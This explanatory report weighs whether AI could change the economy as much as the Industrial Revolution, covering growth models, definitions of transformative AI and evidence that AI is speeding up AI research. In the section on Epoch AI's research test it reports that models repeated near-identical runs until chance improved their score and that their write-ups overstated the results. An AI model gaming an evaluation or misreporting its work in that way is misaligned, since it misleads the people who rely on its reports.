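# Could AI Change the World as Much as the Industrial Revolution, and How Should Its Benefits Be Weighed Against Its Risks?

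## What did the Industrial Revolution change, and what would it take for AI to match it?

The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain around 1760, replaced hand production with machines, factories and coal power, and started a rise in incomes that continues today. On 13 July 2026, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers published a statement, *We Must Act Now*, on the possibility that AI will bring about a larger change. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University; Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, then on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 people had signed it at its release, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

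Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* printed the four-sentence text in full. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could drive a transformation of the economy "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and they urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start work now on steering AI so that it complements people. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Silicon Canals reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark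 also signed, but that their companies did not.

In the statement, AI *may* become more powerful, and this *could* transform the economy. A signatory can accept that the change is possible and worth preparing for without thinking it likely. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had forecast only small gains from AI, could therefore sign without contradicting himself. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-range predictions about AI, points out that his forecast covered ten years and that he was sceptical of predictions beyond that. According to Axios, the reason he gave for signing had more to do with the direction of AI development than the size of its effects. He regards the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, as a plan to displace people from meaningful work. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution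 objected that policymakers would be steering AI before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine.

Axios attributes the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". The statement includes no measure of "larger", for example. Knowing how large the Industrial Revolution was helps in choosing one.

### A slow start

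Average income in Britain rose very little at first. Clark Nardinelli, writing in the economics encyclopedia Econlib, reports the economic historian N. F. R. Crafts's estimates of average income at four dates. The growth rates below are calculated from those estimates.

| Period | British income per person (1970 US dollars) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | $400 to $430 | 0.2% |
| 1800–1830 | $430 to $500 | 0.5% |
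| 1830–1860 | $500 to $800 | 1.6% |

Income takes more than three centuries to double at 0.2% annual growth, but 44 years at 1.6%. Someone born in 1760 who lived to 70 saw average income rise by a quarter, and for much of that time ordinary workers' wages hardly rose. Average income doubled over the full century, while in the United States it now doubles about every 35 years.

Average incomes partly understate what the new machines achieved, because Britain also faced a long series of wars, failed harvests and fast population growth in these decades. Nardinelli cites a simulation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, which found that without the new technology, population growth could have substantially reduced income per person between 1760 and 1830. If so, a good part of the early gain from industry went into keeping income per person steady as the population grew.

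Growth also lasted, unlike the bursts of prosperity in earlier societies. For centuries, periods of falling income had cancelled out those gains. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) follows Mokyr in calling the Industrial Revolution a "phase transition", after which the economy worked by different rules.

American figures show the later course of that growth most clearly. The economist Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts US income per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise at around 2% a year. Growth cannot have been that fast for long before 1870, because extending the same rate backwards would put income at $300 a year by the 1750s, less than a dollar a day and barely enough to keep a person alive.

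### Six measures over three thousand years

The Industrial Revolution changed more than income. Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human well-being that go back to 1000 BCE. The study was a personal project, published while he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found six usable series: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and war-making capacity, which he used as a proxy for overall technological power.

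All six curves are nearly flat until about 1800 and then improve sharply. Average life expectancy stayed between 25 and 30 years for almost all of recorded history, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. The economist J. Bradford DeLong estimates that world output per person stayed between $90 and $200 (in 1990 international dollars) until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. No other event in the record changed the curves nearly as much. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, yet it had no lasting effect on any of them. He adds that a universal cure for cancer would lengthen the average American life by 2.83 years, less than a tenth of the gain in life expectancy since industrialisation.

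Muehlhauser acknowledges that his data are rough. He found no long-run figures for happiness or the quality of social life. For the centuries before industry, some of his lines are smooth curves he drew to fit historians' general impressions. The energy and war-making series cover only the most advanced regions of the West and the East. He also assumed, for convenience, that the Industrial Revolution caused the bends, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong". Even the size of the rise in income is uncertain. DeLong's figures imply that world income per person grew more than 30-fold between 1800 and 2000. Angus Maddison's, which HumanProgress reports, imply growth of less than 12-fold between 1800 and 2008. Both series show a break with the past, but the increase AI would have to match differs between them by a factor of nearly three.

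Most of what people now credit to the Industrial Revolution came more than a hundred years after it began, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and much else. DeLong estimates that output per person rose nearly tenfold in the twentieth century alone.

### What "transformative AI" means

Open Philanthropy also gave the comparison its standard name. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural revolution (the move from hunting and gathering to farming) or the industrial one. Since this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed test that a system could pass in any of three ways:

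- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then transforms the world.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that drives the change directly.

None of these requires a human-like mind. A system that lacks many human abilities might still be transformative if it were good enough at science, so the term is broader than AGI or "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every field. The change also doesn't have to be welcome to meet the definition, so a world under permanent AI surveillance could qualify.

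Readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean something smaller, the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for the current wave of digital technology. In 2019 Muehlhauser published *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* to correct them. He plotted his six measures again to show that the effects of the supposed second and third industrial revolutions are barely visible beside the change that followed the first.

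Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to settle what "transformative AI" means by splitting the term into levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
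| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, and enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", so readers have to check which sense a writer intends. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also note that no single invention has ever reached this top level alone. The Industrial Revolution came from a cluster of technologies. They think AI might be an exception, since it is a general method that yields many technologies, from language processing to robotics.

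### General purpose technologies and productivity

Economists call the parallels in the middle row of that table general purpose technologies. These start out with much room for improvement, spread through the whole economy, acquire many uses and prompt further inventions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises 1995 work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who described them as engines of growth that depend on complementary inventions in other industries. An electric motor, for example, does little for a factory until someone redesigns the factory around it. The need for such changes is one reason steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity.

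AI could be a technology of this kind and still fall well short of a second Industrial Revolution. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that US income grew at about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period without seeming to change the rate. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, calling AI "the new electricity" implies that growth will continue much as before.

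Economists have therefore looked for a numerical definition of transformative AI. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) review several in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The investor Vinod Khosla defines it as AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. They object that the economy has probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800, and people moved on to new ones. Another definition requires total output to grow by at least 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. Ajeya Cotra used a similar threshold, 20–30% annual growth in world output, in research for Open Philanthropy. Other writers define the term by what machines can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, regardless of what happens to growth.

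A year later the same three economists chose a different yardstick. In the research agenda that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, transformative AI is AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Nobody observes it directly. Economists work out its growth as a remainder:

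TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1.5%, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Extra capital then accounts for one percentage point of growth and extra work for another. The remaining percentage point is TFP growth, the part that comes from better methods, better organisation and new ideas.

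*AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that AI can raise output through either channel. Data centres and software are capital, and adding more of them raises output even if nothing else changes. AI can also improve decisions, speed up invention and make better use of existing resources, so the same labour and capital produce more. Only this second effect counts towards the TFP definition, so an investment boom in data centres could raise output for years without bringing transformative AI in this sense any closer.

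### Four meanings of "comparable"

These definitions disagree partly because they compare different things, such as the rate of growth or the eventual size, breadth or speed of the change. AI could match the Industrial Revolution on one of these but not another.

Even the change in growth rate can be measured in two ways. On Crafts's figures, British growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 1.6%, an eight- or ninefold increase. The same multiple would raise today's American rate from 2% to between 16% and 18%, which would be unlike anything in economic history. The same increase in percentage points, 1.4, would raise it to 3.4%, which would make for a very good few decades.

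The eventual size of the Industrial Revolution's income gains is easier to match, because income grows anyway. Britain's income only doubled between 1760 and 1860, so matching that century's gains is a low bar. The fairer test is how much richer people become than they would have been without AI. By that test, AI could have an enormous effect without making growth any faster than it is now. At 2% a year, income rises sevenfold in a century. If growth would otherwise have faded out and AI kept it at 2%, most of that rise would be due to AI.

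Breadth concerns how many parts of life change. After 1800, people became healthier, wealthier and politically freer, and used more energy, though not everywhere at once. AI might multiply output but leave some of these unchanged, or reduce political freedom. National accounts would be a poor measure of breadth, and they may miss part of the economic change too. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise Coyle and Poquiz's argument that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of total output, leaves out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

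*We Must Act Now* predicts that AI's effects will differ from past change most in their speed. A convenient yardstick is American income per person, which rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, and 18-fold or a little more if growth since then is included. How long it would take to repeat that rise depends on the growth rate.

| Growth in income per person | Time to double | Time to rise 18-fold |
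|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 146 years |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 59 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 30 years |
| 30% a year | under 3 years | 11 years |

At 10% a year, one working life would contain as much growth as the period from the first electric lights to the present. This does not depend on the exact multiple. Our World in Data (2025) gives a lower estimate, a 13-fold rise between 1860 and 2022, which growth of 10% a year would match in 27 years.

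The TFP definition implies something slower. If past TFP growth is taken as about 1% a year, three to five times the average is 3–5%. A more productive economy also builds up more capital, which in a standard growth model adds about half as much again, so income per worker would grow by 4.5–7.5% a year. An 18-fold rise would then take between 40 and 66 years. In the release accompanying the statement, Korinek warned that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. An 18-fold rise in income within a few years would require growth near the bottom row of the table or beyond it.

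Growth in the United States has stayed close to the rate in the top row for 150 years. Jones emphasizes that steadiness but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

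## Why might AI make economic growth accelerate?

A firm can buy more machines, and a country that saves more of its income can build more factories and power stations, but neither can add to the supply of workers in the same way. The number of workers depends on births, deaths and migration, and families tend to have fewer children as they get richer. Economists call machines, buildings and energy "accumulable", unlike labour, according to the science magazine Discover. The main argument for faster growth is that AI could remove this difference. If machines could do any job, their output could pay for more machines to do more work, which would increase output again.

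### An economy without workers

Economists often start from this equation:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about a third. Because α is below one, each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers stays the same. Doubling K alone raises Y by about 26%.

A country invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, so capital grows at s·Y/K − δ. If s = 20%, δ = 5% and the country has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, roughly the ratio in a rich country, capital grows by 1.7% a year at first. But output grows more slowly than capital, so replacing worn-out capital takes up a growing share of investment. Growth stops once the country has $4 of capital per $1 of output, by which time output has risen by about 15%.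 Further growth requires more workers or a higher A.

Now suppose machines do all the work. Then α equals one and labour drops out:

Y = A·K

Twice as many machines make twice the output, so the economy grows at a rate of s·A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is the output per unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With A = 1/3, the economy starts at the same 1.7% a year, but growth no longer slows over time, even without new inventions or extra people. More productive machines raise A and therefore the growth rate.

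| Yearly output per $1 of machines (A) | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3 years | 1.7% |
| $0.67 | 18 months | 8.3% |
| $1.33 | 9 months | 21.7% |
| $1.75 | about 7 months | 30% |

Full automation does not guarantee faster growth, since growth in the top row is slightly below the American average of the past 150 years. The machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. Once they are, small improvements raise growth a great deal. Doubling A twice multiplies growth by thirteen, because wear subtracts the same five percentage points in every row.

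The other two numbers could change as well. If the country invested 40% of its output, machines that took 14 months to produce output worth their cost would be enough for 30% growth. But computer chips lose their value faster than buildings. If a fifth of the machines wore out or became obsolete each year, growth in the third row would fall from 21.7% to 6.7%.

*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys many variants of this model, whose possible outcomes range from falling output to infinite output in finite time. A later version of the survey concludes that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth in nearly all of these models.

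Partial automation can raise growth too. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) presents a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which long-run growth in income per person equals productivity growth divided by the fraction of tasks that people still do. If productivity grows by 1.33% a year, income per person grows by 2% when machines do a third of the tasks, 4% when they do two thirds and 13% when they do nine tenths. Jones points out that the model fits twentieth-century automation badly, because growth and capital's share of income both stayed steady. One explanation is that some essential tasks, called weak links, limit output however cheap the other tasks become.

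### Machines that produce ideas

With a fixed A, an automated economy grows fast but at a constant rate. For growth to keep rising, A has to rise, and that takes research. Jones describes research with an "idea production function", which in its simplest form is:

yearly increase in A = S·A^φ

S is research effort, and the exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is positive, earlier ideas help researchers find more. When it is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more work. If φ is zero, a given research effort adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows. Research effort must then grow as fast as A to keep the percentage steady.

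With a constant number of researchers, growth speeds up only if φ is above one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A value that low would explain why rich countries have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

If AI does the research, capital takes the place of researchers:

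yearly increase in A = K·A^φ

A higher A now helps research in two ways: directly, through φ, and by raising output, which pays for more research machines. If people still make all the goods, output is proportional to A, and the stock of research machines grows roughly in line with output. The yearly increase in A is then proportional to A^(1+φ), and its growth rate is proportional to A^φ, so growth speeds up whenever φ is above zero. Automating research therefore lowers the threshold φ must exceed for growth to accelerate from one to zero. This is a large change, but φ could also be below zero.

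If machines make the goods as well, growth can keep rising whatever the value of φ. Capital grows at a rate of s·A − δ, so as long as investment exceeds wear, every improvement in A makes the stock of machines grow faster.

The idea production function is disputed. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the rising number of researchers doesn't prove that φ is low. A larger population may support more kinds of product, with researchers spread across them. When one product becomes too hard to improve, firms replace it with another that has more room for improvement. In that case, ideas would get harder to find for each product but not in the economy as a whole.

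Some of these equations produce infinite output by a particular date, which economists call a singularity. Nobody expects infinite output, but the models suggest extremely fast growth before physical limits take over. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even the mathematical result is harder to get than recent models imply. It depends on how long each round of improvement takes, for example to train a better AI and have it design the next one. If each round takes at least three months, there can be only four rounds a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without a singularity.

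### Growth has accelerated before

The idea loop may have operated for most of human history, with people instead of machines. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer showed that world population had grown faster as it got larger, as this account predicts. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger and more populous ones had more advanced technology.

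The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI workers would restore it. On this view, the steady 2% annual growth of the past 150 years is an interruption in a much longer acceleration.

However, the evidence for that longer acceleration is weak. Nobody measured world output or population in 5000 BCE, and the figures in long-run datasets are largely guesses. Ben Garfinkel made this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). We can't tell from these figures whether growth accelerated smoothly, which would suggest more acceleration to come, or rose in a few separate jumps, such as farming and industry, each with its own causes. Kremer's comparison of regions avoids the problem of ancient data, but it uses only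 a handful of cases.

Britain's take-off is much better documented, and it supports a different argument, about replacing a scarce input. *Explosive growth from substitution*, another forum essay, draws on a model of the British economy that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson published in 2025. Before industrialization, the scarce input was land, which was fixed in supply and provided food, wood for fuel and fodder for horses. Rents stayed nearly flat from about 1750, even though population, wages and the capital stock all rose quickly, which should have made land scarcer and sent rents soaring. The essay concludes that the economy had become less dependent on land, most plausibly because steam engines and coal replaced energy from fields and forests.

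If this is right, replacing a scarce input was enough to cause the take-off, even without faster improvement elsewhere. The farming revolution also raised productivity but left people as dependent on land as before. But flat rents are indirect evidence, and imported food and cotton, grown on other countries' land, could also have kept rents down.

AI would have to replace labour as coal replaced land, and there is little sign of that so far. The essay notes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had. The essay suggests watching how much labour it takes to supply AI, from designing chips to building data centres and generating power. If that supply chain still needs many people, AI still depends on the input it is supposed to replace. Nobody has seriously estimated how much labour the supply chain uses.

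### What the models find

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined a range of standard growth models. It found that if machines can replace labour throughout the economy, many of these models produce explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year or more. Davidson concluded that such growth was plausible this century, but he did not claim that the models could settle the question.

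William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs that growth had begun to accelerate. In the model of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), growth takes off if computing can easily replace other inputs, because the economy then shifts towards the input whose price is falling fastest. This shift should be visible in national statistics, such as faster productivity growth or a rising share of income for capital. Most of the tests were negative, and the trends that did fit would have taken many decades to reach the threshold for takeoff. But his data predate the current generation of AI, so we can't infer much from the tests about what it will do. Naudé, using an ideas production function, also concludes that explosive growth is not imminent.

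Erdil and Besiroglu ask how explosive growth could fail to happen even if AI can do most human work. They give two reasons to expect it besides the restored idea loop. The AI workforce could expand very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time would produce a burst of output. They then weigh nine objections. They think physical limits are remote because the Earth receives about a thousand times more power from the Sun than people use. They think difficulty building robots would more likely delay explosive growth than prevent it. They consider regulation the strongest objection and give it up to a one-in-three chance of stopping explosive growth. Discover reports that they put the overall odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

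Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, published a larger model called GATE in 2025. In it, spending on computing makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. Growth rises well above its historical rate while people still do many of the tasks. This result depends on the assumption that enough computing will eventually automate any task.

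These models mostly assume that work is automated across the economy, but AI companies plan to automate their own research first, and many people in the industry expect the rest to follow. In a 2025 talk, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examined the claim that automated AI researchers would then solve robotics and whatever else remained.

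*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help one another. For example, better software speeds up work on chips, and better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also funds more research of every kind. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

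Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, although the 5% does not mean that AI has to take over most of the economy first. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about automating research than about automating production, because they find that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies offer the first chance to test the idea loop, because they both make AI and use it heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's programs as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, researchers must be getting more than twice as much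 done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

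Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers.

A doubling of progress would mean that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure:

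1. Better algorithms and more computing power both improve AI. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which means four to nine times.
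3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If these figures are right, the loop is already strong, but scarce computing power and harder problems offset most of its effect.

The timing has another possible explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the speed-up. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers and taught them to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same method later.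 METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. When it included all developers' models, it found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast.

OpenAI's figures raise a similar problem. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which records how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called loss, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

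AI may have helped, but the slow years before the break also need explaining. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect almost at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, score almost the same. OpenAI's progress in between came mainly from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. There are also few test data from the company, and Ord suspects that the break may be an artefact of measurement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

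*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI of whether AI can do research on its own. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. At comparable training times, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, while Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

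GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher but still did not match the published method, even though it had already learned that method from its training data. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar result. Agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers and completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' findings.

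These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people still choose the problems and check the results. They are evidence against the six-year simulation's assumption that software research is fully automated. But one training method and two papers are a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself if each one-point gain on a common capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15%. AI progress would then keep accelerating even without more researchers or computing power. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over a ten-point gain, that compounds to a 2.4-fold rise in research productivity, short of the fourfold rise needed. They made this estimate in September 2026,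 before METR's report, and they think the loop has been getting stronger.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI's contribution to research could grow. AI might become able to do more of the research tasks, or it might do the same tasks with less computing power, which works like adding researchers. Only the first makes research less dependent on people.

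Even a self-sustaining loop inside AI companies might do little for the wider economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most work requires. The loop needs only narrow abilities, so models could improve very quickly at AI research while remaining poor at running a hospital or building a house.

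## Why might the acceleration be slow or small?

Work that AI does badly could hold back the whole economy, however good AI becomes at everything else. A hospital with perfect software for reading scans still needs people to examine patients and operate on them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. Jones points out in slides from May 2026 that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

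The idea that such weak links limit output comes partly from a 1993 model by Kremer, called the O-ring model after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones uses weak links to explain why any acceleration would probably be slow. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, although AI could do harm much sooner.

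### What would unlimited software be worth?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model. Production consists of many tasks, and total output Y depends on the amount of each:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the amount of the first task done, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as the amount of that task goes to infinity. Because the other terms remain, total output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

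The equation is simplest when σ = 0.5, because both exponents then equal −1:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

If a trip takes an hour by train and an hour on foot, an infinitely fast train would only halve the travel time. Tasks that remain scarce limit economic output in the same way. Making other tasks free and unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of income that now pays for those tasks. Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would add about 2%. An unlimited supply of half of all tasks would double output, and 90% would raise it tenfold.

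For other values of σ, the multiplier is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula.

| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | ×1.005 | ×1.009 | ×1.02 | ×1.06 |
| Half of all human work | 33% | ×1.11 | ×1.19 | ×1.5 | ×3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | ×1.19 | ×1.35 | ×2 | ×8 |
| Nine tenths of all tasks | 90% | ×1.8 | ×2.7 | ×10 | ×1,000 |

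Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and take cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, to be about half of all human work. With these assumptions, even an infinite supply of cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Jones's essay, which counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs and finds that replacing all of it raises output by 19%. That result corresponds to σ = 0.2.

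These gains look small partly because the formula assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If machines take over half of the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the other half. In an economy where labour is the only input and σ = 0.5, that move would double output a second time, to four times its original level. Jones and Tonetti's full model allows people to move, so its long-run results are a better guide than the table.

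The results in the table also depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti rely on two kinds of evidence that σ is low. Economists have often estimated how easily capital replaces labour overall, and the average in one review of that research is 0.3. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These should be upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of shifting whole tasks to machines.

The second piece of evidence comes from a test like Nordhaus's. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If substitution were easy, the share would have kept rising. Its fall supports a low σ, but it is weak evidence of how many tasks AI will leave for people, because the computers of those years could not do most jobs at any price.

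### How much past growth came from automation?

In the model, a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Both cost the same at that point, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving while people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate from 1950 with one today who has no computer. Today's graduate probably isn't much better at inverting matrices or writing essays.

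This gives a simple equation for productivity growth:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything unrelated to automation. In US private business, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 3.6 by capital's share of 0.35 gives about 1.3 points a year from automation. This is slightly more than all of TFP growth, so the baseline is slightly negative.

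They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. TFP growth since then would have been at least 87% lower. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42% in 2023, and better machines would hardly have mattered. For retail and software, where the calculation starts in 1987, TFP growth would have been about half as high.

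A sceptic about AI can take this as evidence that even very capable machines achieve little while they are confined to a few tasks. But it also implies that most growth came from giving machines new tasks, and AI might speed that up.

The calculation depends on which tasks machines did in each decade, but official statistics don't record this. Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool. They used it to list at least 100 essential tasks for an industry and rate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these ratings, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

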